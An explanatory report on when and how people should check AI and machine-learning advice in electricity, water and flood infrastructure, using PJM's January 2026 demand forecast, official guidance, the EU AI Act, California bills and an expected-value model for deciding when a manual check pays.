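# Human checking of AI advice in life-critical utilities and infrastructure planning

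## How AI advice enters utility work, and what a manual check is

Companies and public agencies that supply electricity, water and gas, or protect land from floods, use computer models to forecast demand and hazards and to recommend responses. Many of these models now use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer. A staff member usually decides whether to act on a model's output before it affects a pump, valve or power plant. That person has limited time and has to judge which outputs to check and how.

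PJM, the organisation that runs the high-voltage grid across a region from Chicago to Philadelphia and Richmond, faced such a decision in January 2026. On Thursday the 22nd, its staff had a forecast that demand would reach 147,347 megawatts (MW) at eight the following Tuesday morning, about 3,000 MW above the winter record. Arctic air and a snowstorm were coming. Gas for the weekend traded as one package, from Saturday morning to Tuesday morning, and PJM had until nine on Friday morning, 95 hours before the expected peak, to call up the plants that needed it. Once started, some of these plants had to stay on for at least 72 hours. The timetable comes from PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), a set of slides reviewing the event.

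PJM called up the plants. Tuesday was 6°F warmer than the forecast made on the 22nd, schools and government offices stayed shut, and demand peaked at 140,049 MW on the 29th. For the ten days from 24 January, the region's independent market monitor counted $805 million in "uplift", payments that cover a plant's costs when market prices do not. Some of that would probably have been paid even with a perfect forecast. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026) explains that PJM also started plants early because gas supplies were uncertain and some machinery does not start reliably in deep cold.

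The decision was not necessarily a mistake. In February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, grid operators cut off 23,418 MW of demand, which POWER's *Five Winters After Uri* describes as the largest controlled disconnection of its kind in US history. The trade site Energy Central puts the deaths in that storm at more than 200. That total is a poor measure of the harm blackouts do, because the same site counts at least 153 deaths in the January 2026 storm, when the high-voltage system held. T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026) reports that federal regulators and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, later listed early plant commitments among the reasons the system held and load forecasting among the things to improve. PJM's staff also could not have relied on a rule of subtracting a few thousand megawatts from every winter forecast,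 because the temperature error had gone the other way five weeks earlier. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists weather colder than forecast among the difficulties of mid-December.

The person at the desk would have had the same problem whether a neural network or an older statistical formula had produced the 147,347.

### Life-critical tasks, control rooms and the Purdue levels

A utility task is life-critical when a wrong or missed action can kill or injure people. Keeping power on through a freeze, closing a floodgate and dosing drinking water are life-critical tasks, but drafting a customer's monthly energy report is not. The label depends more on the task and its circumstances than on the software. PJM had forecast demand through another cold spell just days before, from 16 to 21 January, and that time it did not need to commit gas plants in advance for the weekend and reported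 no significant challenges.

The equipment that carries out such tasks is called operational technology (OT). It includes the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical machinery, as opposed to the information technology that handles documents and payroll. In a control room, operators watch readings from that machinery and send instructions to it, or to the crews and plant owners who run it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid engineers work. When a line is overloaded, an engineer can reroute power by changing how the grid is connected, shift generation from one plant to another, draw on batteries or limit consumption. The engineer thinks of a remedy, tests it in a simulator, and tries another if it fails. Automated assistants play little part so far.

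The Purdue model, a standard way of sorting industrial computers by their distance from the machinery, shows where AI can enter utility work. The examples below come from guidance for infrastructure owners that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote with agencies from several other countries.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Sensor readings that train a predictive model |
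| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | A lightweight model inside the controller that flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the systems behind them | A model that detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of operating data for a whole site | A model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
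| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | A language model that helps with business workflows |

The agencies' table includes potential uses as well as established ones, so it doesn't show how common each use is. Predictive models tend to be used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, tend to be used at levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the lower levels. Distance from the machinery is only a rough guide to danger. Software can compute a demand forecast far from any plant, and the forecast doesn't operate any equipment, but PJM's staff used one to choose which plants to run.

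### Forecasts, recommended actions and commands

A model can forecast a quantity, such as demand at eight on Tuesday, or recommend an action, such as starting certain plants or opening a breaker. It can also issue a command, which the system sends to the equipment itself. Forecasts and recommended actions are advice because a person still decides what to do with them. A command is advice only if the software holds it until someone approves it. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, because the action cannot proceed without a person's consent. The phrase is also used more loosely. CISA and ASD's ACSC, for example, include safety thresholds that bring in an operator when a reading crosses a limit.

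A forecast can determine much of the action that follows. PJM's staff based many decisions on a forecast of a record peak for Tuesday. On Saturday the 24th, they asked operators of oil-fired turbines with 32 hours or less of fuel to hold them back and save the oil for the extended cold. Operators held back about 90 units. Anyone who wanted to question that request would have had to examine the demand and weather forecasts behind it.

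When AI recommends actions, engineers would review remedies instead of devising them. Mussi and colleagues present an industry-proposed use case in which an AI assistant suggests remedies for overloaded lines and learns from the operators' responses. Reviewing is quicker, but it encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking. When AI issues commands, the main difficulty is speed. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

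### Four kinds of check

"Human oversight" covers at least four activities, which differ in when they happen and in what they can catch.

The simplest form of human checking is approval of each action, where nothing happens until a person agrees. This is a manual check in the strict sense, meaning that someone examines a piece of advice before acting on it and has the power to reject or change it. Rejecting or changing the advice is an override. Approval alone guarantees very little, because a person can approve advice without examining it, or examine it carefully but have nothing to compare it with.

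A person can check AI advice by comparing it with an independent source, such as a second model, another sensor, or a visit to the site. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to test AI output against voltage readings, vibration or temperature sensors, and their own senses. Independence is hard to get, as PJM's forecast shows. In its review, PJM defended the forecast of 147,000 MW as logical: the previous winter's record was 144,000, load growth since then added about 2,000, and forecast temperatures below those of the record day added roughly 2,000 more. An engineer who did that sum on 22 January would have accepted the load forecast, because both relied on the same incorrect weather forecast. Only a source with a different temperature forecast for Tuesday could have exposed the error. Models that have learned from the same records also tend to err together, so a second model may not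 be an independent check.

Under supervision with power to stop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In one railway mode that Mussi and colleagues describe, software monitors trains and tracks, detects a disruption, chooses a new schedule and carries it out. Supervisors review how the system performs and adjust settings such as which trains get priority. In the alternative they describe, staff and software each propose schedules and test the other's. Supervision takes less work from hour to hour, but it protects against a bad action only if the supervisor notices the action and can reverse it before it does harm.

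A later audit compares logged advice with what happened. It comes too late to change the action taken, but it can improve the next one. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives PJM's average load forecast error for January 2026 as 1.73% over all hours and 1.87% at the daily peaks. Both averages are small, and they include the week of the storm. The forecast made on 22 January for the 27th was at least 5% too high, given that demand never passed 140,049 MW during the storm. Some of the gap between that error and the monthly average may come from lead time, because a forecast made five days ahead is usually less accurate than one made the previous afternoon. Still, a monthly average consists mostly of ordinary days, so an auditor who reads only the average learns little about the mornings that matter most.

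Audits can also be slow. ERCOT runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electric load. Its August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, reports that ERCOT's rule-based checks on market prices could leave some errors undetected for more than six months.

### Minutes in operations, decades in planning

Every check before action has to finish by what Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. For an overloaded power line, the deadline is when heat has expanded the metal so far that the line disconnects automatically, and a remedy may have to start within minutes. For the weekend gas plants, the last time to decide came almost four days before the peak.

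A manual check cannot catch some forecast errors because the information needed to spot them does not yet exist. PJM publishes its day-ahead demand forecast by 1 p.m. School closures lower demand, but schools announce them between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., shortly before the morning peak between 7 and 9 a.m. Even a careful check at 1 p.m. could not have revealed which schools would close. During Winter Storm Fern, demand in Texas also fell short of the original forecast, partly because of extra cloud cover (ERCOT, *Winter Storm Fern*, 2026).

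A major advantage in operations is that staff soon learn whether a forecast was right. By noon on Tuesday, PJM's staff knew how far off the forecast had been, and an hourly forecast can be tested this way 24 times a day.

An agency deciding on a seawall, a reservoir or a transmission line has months or years to examine a model's recommendation, but almost no outcomes to check it against. For example, a wall built to withstand a storm with a 1% chance of arriving in any year has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of going fifty years without facing one. Other damage, such as the slow narrowing of a beach beside the wall, may take years to become visible. By then the people who approved the model's advice may have retired, and the agency can't quickly undo the decision. Later audits, which are useful for demand forecasts, come too late to do much for the structure in question. Checking the advice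 therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison made before construction, and on whether the planners gave the model the right goal.

### Current uses

Forecasting is the best-documented use. In August 2025 ERCOT had two machine-learning tools in service, one predicting how much charge the grid's batteries hold and the other predicting the demand of large customers with variable consumption. Both tools update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT lists wind and solar forecasting among the industry's possible uses of machine learning. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a September 2025 Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution, states that grid operators already use AI to predict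 swings in supply and demand.

Stewart and colleagues also list monitoring transmission lines and isolating faults among existing uses. At ERCOT, many other uses in outage management were still proposals in August 2025, including language models that would estimate when power will return and rank repairs. A language model that would recommend emergency steps, such as cutting off some customers, was also still a proposal. The same white paper acknowledges that these models are probabilistic, which limits their reliability in critical applications.

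Predictive maintenance, which means repairing equipment when a model expects it to fail, appears in both the ERCOT paper and the cyber security agencies' guidance. The agencies discuss a fictional model meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk they name is that staff might replace good equipment too early. In March 2025, Dairyland Power Cooperative presented a related tool, a private generative AI system called VoltWrite. Stewart and colleagues describe inspectors using it in the field through augmented-reality glasses.

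The operators' papers here concern electricity, but advice can enter water and flood work in the same way. In flood warning, a model predicts the water level from rainfall and upstream river readings, and an official decides whether to close a gate or tell people to leave. In water treatment, a model can suggest a chemical dose based on measurements of the incoming water, and an operator accepts or changes it. A system that sets the dose itself is issuing a command rather than giving advice.

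Utilities sometimes acquire AI without setting out to. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build their own models from those that buy products with AI built in or install devices that contain it, such as smart meters. Large utilities can test several tools and have structured ways to manage the risk. Smaller ones more often buy, and often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change its product. Their staff may not know which figures on a screen come from a learned model. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and anything that relies on them.

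## What rules and official guidance require, and what utilities say they do

After a utility inventories its AI components, someone must still decide which outputs a person has to examine before anyone acts on them. Official texts give limited help with that decision, and most are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems in energy and water supply do not apply until December 2027. In California, two bills to require human review stalled in the legislature.

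In the meantime, NERC's existing reliability standards bind American grid operators whatever software they use. NAES, a company that runs power plants for their owners, advises reviewing AI like any other tool that affects reliability, by asking what data it relies on, who reviews its output and what would happen if it were wrong. A NERC white paper of November 2024 on AI in control rooms leaves the final say with the operator.

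### Passive advice and active control

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published guidance for the people who own and run OT. Its firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies' main reason is that these models can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer that an operator might act on. The agencies also note that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers. An operator who asks again as a check may get two answers and have no way to choose between them.

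It's unclear how much this statement rules out. A language model that opens a breaker has clearly made a decision, but the one ERCOT proposed would recommend emergency steps and leave the decision to a person. The agencies' concern about false information also applies to recommendations, especially if the operator can't test them quickly. But the agencies don't tell owners to avoid such tools, and elsewhere in the guidance they list better decision-making among the benefits of language models. ERCOT expects machine-learning tools to help its operators decide faster at critical moments, when they also have the least time to check advice carefully.

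The agencies call AI that only makes recommendations "passive" and suggest handling its advice through the site's existing change management process, in which staff propose, review and approve changes to equipment. This process suits a repair that can wait until next month but would be far too slow for an overloaded power line. The agencies don't describe a quicker procedure for urgent advice.

They are more cautious about active AI, which influences the controls directly. They advise owners to limit it unless a person is in the loop, and they name three things that can trigger a person's involvement: a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor, or a change in the state of the system. Suppose software sets the chlorine dose at a water works. It could adjust the dose freely within a fixed band and call an operator before going outside the band, when a second chlorine sensor gives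 a different reading from the first, or when the works switches from river water to a reservoir. The operator would then examine a few decisions a day instead of hundreds, but the arrangement depends on someone having chosen the right band.

Alternative sensors are good for checking claims about the present. A technician who doubts a warning about a bearing can measure its vibration or feel whether the housing is hot. Sensors are much less useful for checking a forecast, such as next Tuesday's temperature, because they only measure current conditions.

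The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems when a model's performance drops too far. This is hard for two reasons. First, someone has to be able to run the process without the model, and the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need. A utility that expects to fall back on manual control once every few years would have to practise in between. Second, performance figures, like PJM's monthly averages, come mostly from ordinary days. A model could stay well above its accuracy threshold for years and then fail in the first record freeze, before the figures showed any decline.

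### The generator example

In the agencies' fictional example, a company with high downtime and maintenance costs wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The model would need past sensor readings and maintenance records, and would have to process large amounts of data in near real time. The company would count the project a success if downtime fell by 25%, maintenance costs fell by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness, a common measure of how productively a machine runs, rose by 10%.

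Later in the guidance, the agencies describe how staff should monitor a maintenance model of this kind. The model reads data from the plant and recommends when to take equipment out of service, but it can't change anything in the plant. A separate program checks the model's predictions for outliers using statistical process control, which flags values outside their usual range. Staff follow the results on a dashboard, and a timestamped log records every input and output.

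Suppose the model wrongly recommends shutting down a healthy generator next week. The outlier program may flag the recommendation as unusual. If it doesn't, the maintenance crew still has about a week to take its own measurements before dismantling anything.

A failure that the model misses is much harder to catch, because there is no recommendation to review and the dashboard may look normal. The only risk named in the fictional assessment is that the company might replace equipment too early, though elsewhere the agencies warn that operators can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it. Inspections on a fixed schedule would catch some of these failures, but a company trying to cut maintenance costs by 15% has a reason to do fewer of them.

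The assessment sets numerical targets for savings and limits data collection to 80% of network bandwidth, but it gives no figure for false alarms. Its standard is that they be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them without becoming fatigued. The agencies do tell owners to compare a model's false positives with the base rate of true ones. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 generators, 100 will fail within 30 days. A model that detects 90% of the coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy machines would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. About 85% of its alarms would be false, even though a 5% error rate on healthy machines might have sounded acceptable to the buyer. Staff who learn that most alarms are false may stop looking closely at any of them.

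### Consequence and time in the nuclear regulators' paper

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) have a more systematic way of deciding how much scrutiny a system needs. Their paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts AI systems into four categories by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without a person. The plant operator may have more freedom in how to deploy a system if its failure would have little effect on safety and a person makes the decisions. Scrutiny increases as failure becomes more serious, and the regulators also ask developers to consider the consequences of greater autonomy.

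When failure could seriously affect safety but a person can verify the AI's output before acting on it, as with software that helps to design or maintain safety systems, the regulators call for a robust verification process. When the AI acts with little or no human involvement, such as an algorithm that controls or protects the plant, verification may be technically possible but take too long. In that case the AI has to work properly, or a more robust system has to be in place to limit the damage if it fails.

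A human in the loop is useful only to the extent that they have time to check the advice. If an operator has three minutes to approve a remedy for an overloaded line, but testing the remedy takes ten, the operator formally makes the decision but is in much the same position as someone supervising an autonomous system. A utility would be unwise to treat that approval as its main protection. PJM's staff had hours to examine a forecast on 22 January, so rigorous verification would at least have been feasible.

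The regulators also show how an AI tool that looks low-risk can affect safety. In their example, the tool analyses maintenance data from the turbine side of a nuclear plant, not the reactor, and finds work that the plant could cut back. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip, or shut itself off, more often. Each trip can cause the reactor to trip as well, which places extra demands on its safety systems. An engineer reviewing the recommendations one at a time might find each of them reasonable. To catch the problem, someone has to check how the approved recommendations together affect the rest of the plant.

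Reactor operators are used to equipment they can check by memorising the logic of a circuit and comparing one instrument with another, so they usually notice quickly when something isn't working. Many AI systems give them no comparable way to see how an output follows from the inputs. The regulators expect both too little trust and too much. Some operators may second-guess everything the system does, while others may assume it is always right because it usually works, and stop monitoring it.

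The regulators say there is currently no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. This is a serious gap because nuclear engineers normally decide how much protection a component needs partly by estimating how often it will fail. The regulators' answer is to rely less on the component, for example by using a conventional system to restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range, and independent layers of protection to ensure that no single failure causes an accident. They also remind designers that the simplest suitable technology is usually best and may not be AI.

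The paper states in a disclaimer that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. The three regulators also note that if one of them approved an AI system, the others would not have to accept it.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, calls this "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once, most importantly that it is a safety component. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe such components as systems that directly protect equipment, people or property but that the infrastructure can function without. One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

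On a literal reading of the recital, a demand forecast isn't a safety component, because a grid can't run without one, even though a bad forecast could contribute to a blackout that kills people. A utility that took this reading could conclude that its most consequential model falls outside the rules for high-risk systems. The Act's general definition allows the opposite reading, because it includes components whose failure endangers health and safety.

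The European Commission's draft guidelines, which Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) dates to 19 May 2026, are meant to clarify which AI systems count as high-risk. AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but this system does not qualify because its role is preventive. The Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

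For systems that do count as high-risk, Article 14 sets out what human overseers must be able to do. The supplier has to design the system so that they can:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

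A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign the checking to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A utility that develops a model for its own use would have the supplier's duties as well as the user's.

Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm each output before action, but only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data. A water company could therefore comply by having a well-trained person supervise a system and stop it when necessary, without approving each output. The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it may appear, because a person can know about the bias and still be affected by it.

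These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mondaq reports that, after an agreement in principle on 7 May 2026, the date for critical infrastructure moved to 2 December 2027, which gives utilities 16 more months. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the amending law entered into force on 27 July. European authorities will not have enforcement records on these duties before 2028.

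### California's two attempts

In California, state senator Jerry McNerney tried to pass a law requiring human approval before AI acts. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) contains the text of his first bill through several rounds of amendment. The bill first stated that the legislature intended to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. A later version required human approval instead and added a duty to report AI failures, within four hours if there was a continuing urgent threat to public safety. The July 2025 version had no reporting duty.

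That last version of the bill would have required a person to monitor an AI system in real time and approve any plan or action it proposed before the system carried it out. The agency would have had to assign at least one employee to this work, train that person every year and assess its AI systems annually. Of all the official texts discussed here, this comes closest to requiring a manual check of every piece of advice, but it has a large exception. If the agency's own oversight staff decided that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. Approval is most disruptive for systems that act quickly and often, so the agency could have reviewed many of these only after they acted, even though their mistakes are the hardest to reverse.

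The bill also covered only state agencies, so it would have applied to the Department of Water Resources, which runs California's largest system of state-owned dams and canals, but not to a privately owned electricity company or a city's water department. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) shows that it had passed the Senate by early June 2025. An Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026, six weeks after the date by which agencies would have had to comply.

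Cost may have been one obstacle. According to a California Legislature analysis, CAL FIRE, the state's firefighting agency, reported that it already used human oversight for its AI tools but couldn't say what it cost. The analysts thought CAL FIRE's costs under the bill might range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on staffing.

McNerney introduced a second bill, SB 1011, in February 2026. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reported that it would keep humans in the loop for high-risk AI decisions by electricity and gas utilities. The bill would have required the state's utility regulator to write the detailed standards, including human review in certain operations. A California Legislature analysis lists labour unions as the bill's sponsors, including three local branches of the Utility Workers Union of America.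 The bill's full title includes "Workforce Protection", so its supporters were probably concerned about jobs as well as safety. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the bill passed a committee five to two in May and that the Senate moved it to the inactive file two weeks later at McNerney's request.

### NIST's planned profile

The next official US guidance on this subject may come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a widely used voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In a concept note dated 7 April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced that NIST would develop a version of the framework for critical infrastructure. They asked utilities and others to contribute examples and report points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance. The note gives no date for a draft.

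Most of the note describes what the profile should cover, but two of its examples bear directly on manual checks. One is a plant monitoring system that watches for changes in the environment that fall outside "verified regions of validity", meaning the conditions in which the model has been tested and found to work. The other is an optimisation system that alerts human supervisors when adverse conditions degrade its performance. Together they suggest that a person should check the output when the inputs are unusual, even if the output looks reasonable. A demand forecast for a day colder than any in the training data would then get a closer look, whatever the predicted demand. The note does not say how a utility should draw the boundary of the verified region.

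### How the texts compare

| Text | Who is bound | What triggers a check | What the checker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC | Nobody; voluntary | For recommendations, the site's usual change process. For direct control, a crossed threshold, another sensor's reading or a change of state | Test outputs against other sensors; run the process without AI |
| Paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Nobody; neither requirement nor guidance | Failure could seriously affect safety | Verify the output in the time available; recognise failures and take back control |
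| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | Oversight throughout use; no approval of each output | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system |
| SB 833 (not enacted) | California state agencies | Any proposed plan or action, unless prior approval would be too disruptive | Monitor in real time; approve or refuse |
| SB 1011 (not enacted) | Electricity and gas utilities in California | High-risk AI decisions | Left to the state's utility regulator |
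| Concept note by Sheh and Stanley | Nobody; a plan for voluntary guidance | In its examples, conditions outside the tested range or degraded performance | In its examples, take additional measures when alerted |

The texts agree more about what a checker must be able to do than about when to check. This makes some sense, because almost any overseer needs to understand the system and be able to reject its output, whereas when to check depends on the equipment, the time available and the harm an error could do. But a capable overseer who doesn't know which of the day's 500 outputs to check may still examine the wrong ones.

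### What utilities report

Utilities' public statements broadly match the guidance. At an industry conference in 2026, managers from Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company discussed AI that inspects power lines and substations, usually by looking for defects in images. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that the panel repeatedly stressed that people should validate the AI's outputs. The panel also wanted the software to explain why it had flagged a defect before a utility sent out a crew.

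Erin Henley of Duquesne Light said that for her company trust "boils down to repeatability over accuracy", because consistent results give field staff confidence. This is understandable, since an inspector can learn to work with a tool that always does poorly on rusted bolts much more easily than with one whose mistakes vary from day to day. But a model can also miss the same kind of crack every time. Its consistency would then make staff more confident without making the lines safer, which is close to the complacency that the nuclear regulators warn about.

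The panel's statements are weak evidence about what happens at work. "Validating" an output could mean that an engineer studies each image again, or that someone scrolls through a list of defects and clicks a button. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know:

- how many outputs the system produces and what share of them a person examines;
- how long each examination takes;
- how often the person changes the result, and how often the change turns out to be right.

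The account of the panel contains none of these figures, and neither does CAL FIRE's statement that it already used human oversight. An agency that cannot estimate the cost of its checks may not be recording the staff time they take.

The panel was also small and probably unrepresentative. All three companies are large, and the moderator was a co-founder of Buzz Solutions, which sells AI inspection software. Smaller utilities, which more often buy AI as part of other products, may do things differently. Inspection is also one of the easier tasks to check, since a crew can look at the part before replacing it. Good practice there would be weak evidence of how a control room handles an urgent forecast.

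Such statements could also understate how much checking goes on. Experienced operators may compare forecasts with their own sense of the weather dozens of times a day without anyone calling it validation. Only records of what staff examined and changed could establish how much they check.

### The numbers left to the operator

None of these texts gives a number for when an operator should stop and check. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend thresholds for safe behaviour and for abandoning the AI system but don't suggest values. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, and the nuclear regulators explicitly make no claims about how to quantify the risk in their scheme. SB 833 contained a figure, property damage of more than $500,000, but only to identify the risks an agency should look for in its annual assessment.

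Leaving the numbers out makes sense because a single error limit could not suit both a reactor and a village pumping station. Even on one grid, an error of 3,000 MW matters far more during a freeze than on a mild April afternoon. A fixed number in a statute would also go out of date as models improved. The disadvantage is that the utility, which pays for the staff time, also decides how much checking is enough. An outside inspector could confirm that the utility had set a threshold but would have no official standard for judging whether it was sensible.

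A grid operator might reasonably require a second forecaster to review the forecast whenever predicted peak demand exceeds the record or two weather models differ by more than a few degrees. To set an exact number of degrees, it would have to estimate how often the forecast is wrong in those conditions, what a review costs, how likely the reviewer is to notice an error, and how much harm the error would do.

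## The theory of when a manual check is worth making

The grid operator could use those four estimates, and two more about the harm a reviewer does by rejecting a good forecast, to work out whether a check is worth making. It would calculate the expected value by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong and L the loss if staff act on it. Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. A check catches the error with probability d, which reduces that loss to p·(1 − d)·L. In exchange, the utility pays c for the reviewer's time and any delay. It also takes on a new risk, because reviewers sometimes reject good advice. If they do so with probability f, and each mistaken rejection costs R, the expected cost of these mistakes is (1 − p)·f·R. The check pays when the loss it avoids exceeds the costs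 it adds:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong forecasts and rejects 5% of good ones. Acting on a wrong forecast costs $5 million, a check costs $500, and rejecting a good forecast costs $100,000. These figures and the two values of p in the table are invented.

| | Ordinary day | Record cold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the forecast is wrong (p) | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss avoided (p·d·L) | $3,000 | $600,000 |
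| Expected cost of checking (c + (1 − p)·f·R) | $5,495 | $4,500 |

On an ordinary day the check loses about $2,500 on average. In record cold, for which the model has few past examples, the same check by the same person gains nearly $600,000. The check breaks even when p is about 0.0018, or one wrong forecast in 550.

If two days in every thousand bring record cold, the forecast is wrong on about 0.14% of all days. That is below break-even, so a utility that looked only at average accuracy would never check, and it would forgo about $1.2 million over a thousand days. Checking every day would be even worse, because checks on the 998 ordinary days would lose about $2.5 million. The best policy is to check only on the two cold days, so the trigger should depend on the day's conditions rather than the model's average accuracy.

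Most of the cost on ordinary days comes from the reviewer's own mistakes. Staff time accounts for only $500 of the $5,495, so checking every day would lose money even if reviews were free. A daily check would pay for itself if the reviewer rejected fewer than about 2.5% of good forecasts.

The invented case also keeps R the same in all weather, which makes the check look more worthwhile. A reviewer who wrongly lowers a correct forecast during a freeze could leave the grid short of power. With p at 0.2, the check would stop being worthwhile once a mistaken rejection cost about $15 million, three times the loss from acting on a wrong forecast. The cost could easily get that high on a real grid, where starting too many plants wastes money but starting too few can cause a blackout. An operator might therefore let one reviewer raise a winter forecast but require two to lower it.

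The rule adapts a method from *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method uses the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the prior probability of a failure, and the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit of right ones. A utility usually has the machine already and is deciding whether to add a person, so the rule needs only the person's error rates and the chance that the machine's advice is wrong.

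### Deaths and irreversible harm

The rule requires every loss to be stated in dollars, which is difficult when people may die. A utility can put a value on each life, as governments do when they assess road safety schemes, but the answer then depends heavily on that value. If L were $5 billion instead of $5 million, the break-even p would fall to about one in 550,000. Nobody can estimate a chance of error that small from a few years of records.

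When losses are that large, almost every output is worth checking under the rule, so it is little help to two people with 500 outputs to review. They can still use it to rank the outputs by net gain per minute of attention. A half-hour review with an expected gain of $600,000 should come before a two-hour review with an expected gain of $900,000.

Expected value also treats a certain loss of $5 million as equal to a 1% chance of losing $500 million. A water company might reasonably fear the second far more, since a loss of that size could mean a city without safe water for weeks. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One option is to cap the chance of catastrophe first, then use cost only to choose among the arrangements that stay under the cap.

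A check before acting is more valuable when the harm would be irreversible. If an operator can undo an action within an hour, L is limited to an hour's harm, and a review just after the action may do nearly as well as one before it. But an operator can't take back water released through a floodgate. Waiting keeps both options open, and the basic rule omits the value of this unless someone adds it to L. Waiting isn't always safe, though, because closing a gate an hour late can be just as irreversible as opening it by mistake.

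### What can trigger a check

In practice, nobody in a control room knows p. Staff have to rely on signs that it is higher than usual, and five of these can serve as triggers:

- the software reports low confidence in its advice;
- the inputs lie outside the range of the training data;
- two or more models disagree;
- the advice would breach a physical limit;
- a simulation of the advised action goes badly.

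### Low confidence and calibration

Software can attach a confidence figure to every piece of advice, or it can raise an alarm only when its confidence is low. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest built around such alarms. The 100 participants' programs had to run a simulated grid for a week at a time while an opponent program disconnected about one line a day. The programs could raise an alarm when their own actions seemed unlikely to prevent a blackout. Each alarm used up one unit of the operator's attention, which recovered at 1.5 units a day, up to three units. An alarm counted only if it came more than ten minutes but no more than an hour before the blackout.

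The best program got through 16 of the 24 test weeks without a blackout, and gave a valid alarm in five of the eight that it failed. It averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, so most alarms did not lead to a blackout. Some of those alarms may have been justified, if the program then found a way to prevent a blackout. No human operators took part in the contest, so it can't show how a real person would have responded.

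A confidence figure is a good guide to p only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the advice is right. If a model gives 99.9% confidence for each of 1,000 forecasts, about one of them should be wrong. If five are wrong, staff who trust the figure will skip checks they should make. With the invented costs above, each of those checks would avoid an expected loss of $15,000 and cost about $5,500.

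Conformal prediction adds a calibrated margin of error to almost any model's predictions. In split conformal prediction, engineers set aside some past cases, say 99 days of electricity demand, that they did not use to train the model. They compare forecast with actual demand on each day, rank the 99 errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 2,500 MW. Tomorrow's forecast then comes with a band of 2,500 MW on either side. The band has at least a 90% chance of containing tomorrow's demand, provided that tomorrow and the 99 past days are "exchangeable", which roughly means that shuffling their order would not change the odds.

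That condition is a serious weakness in record weather, because a record freeze is not like a random draw from past days. The guarantee is also an average over all days, so a 95% band could miss on the 18 coldest days of every year and still meet it.

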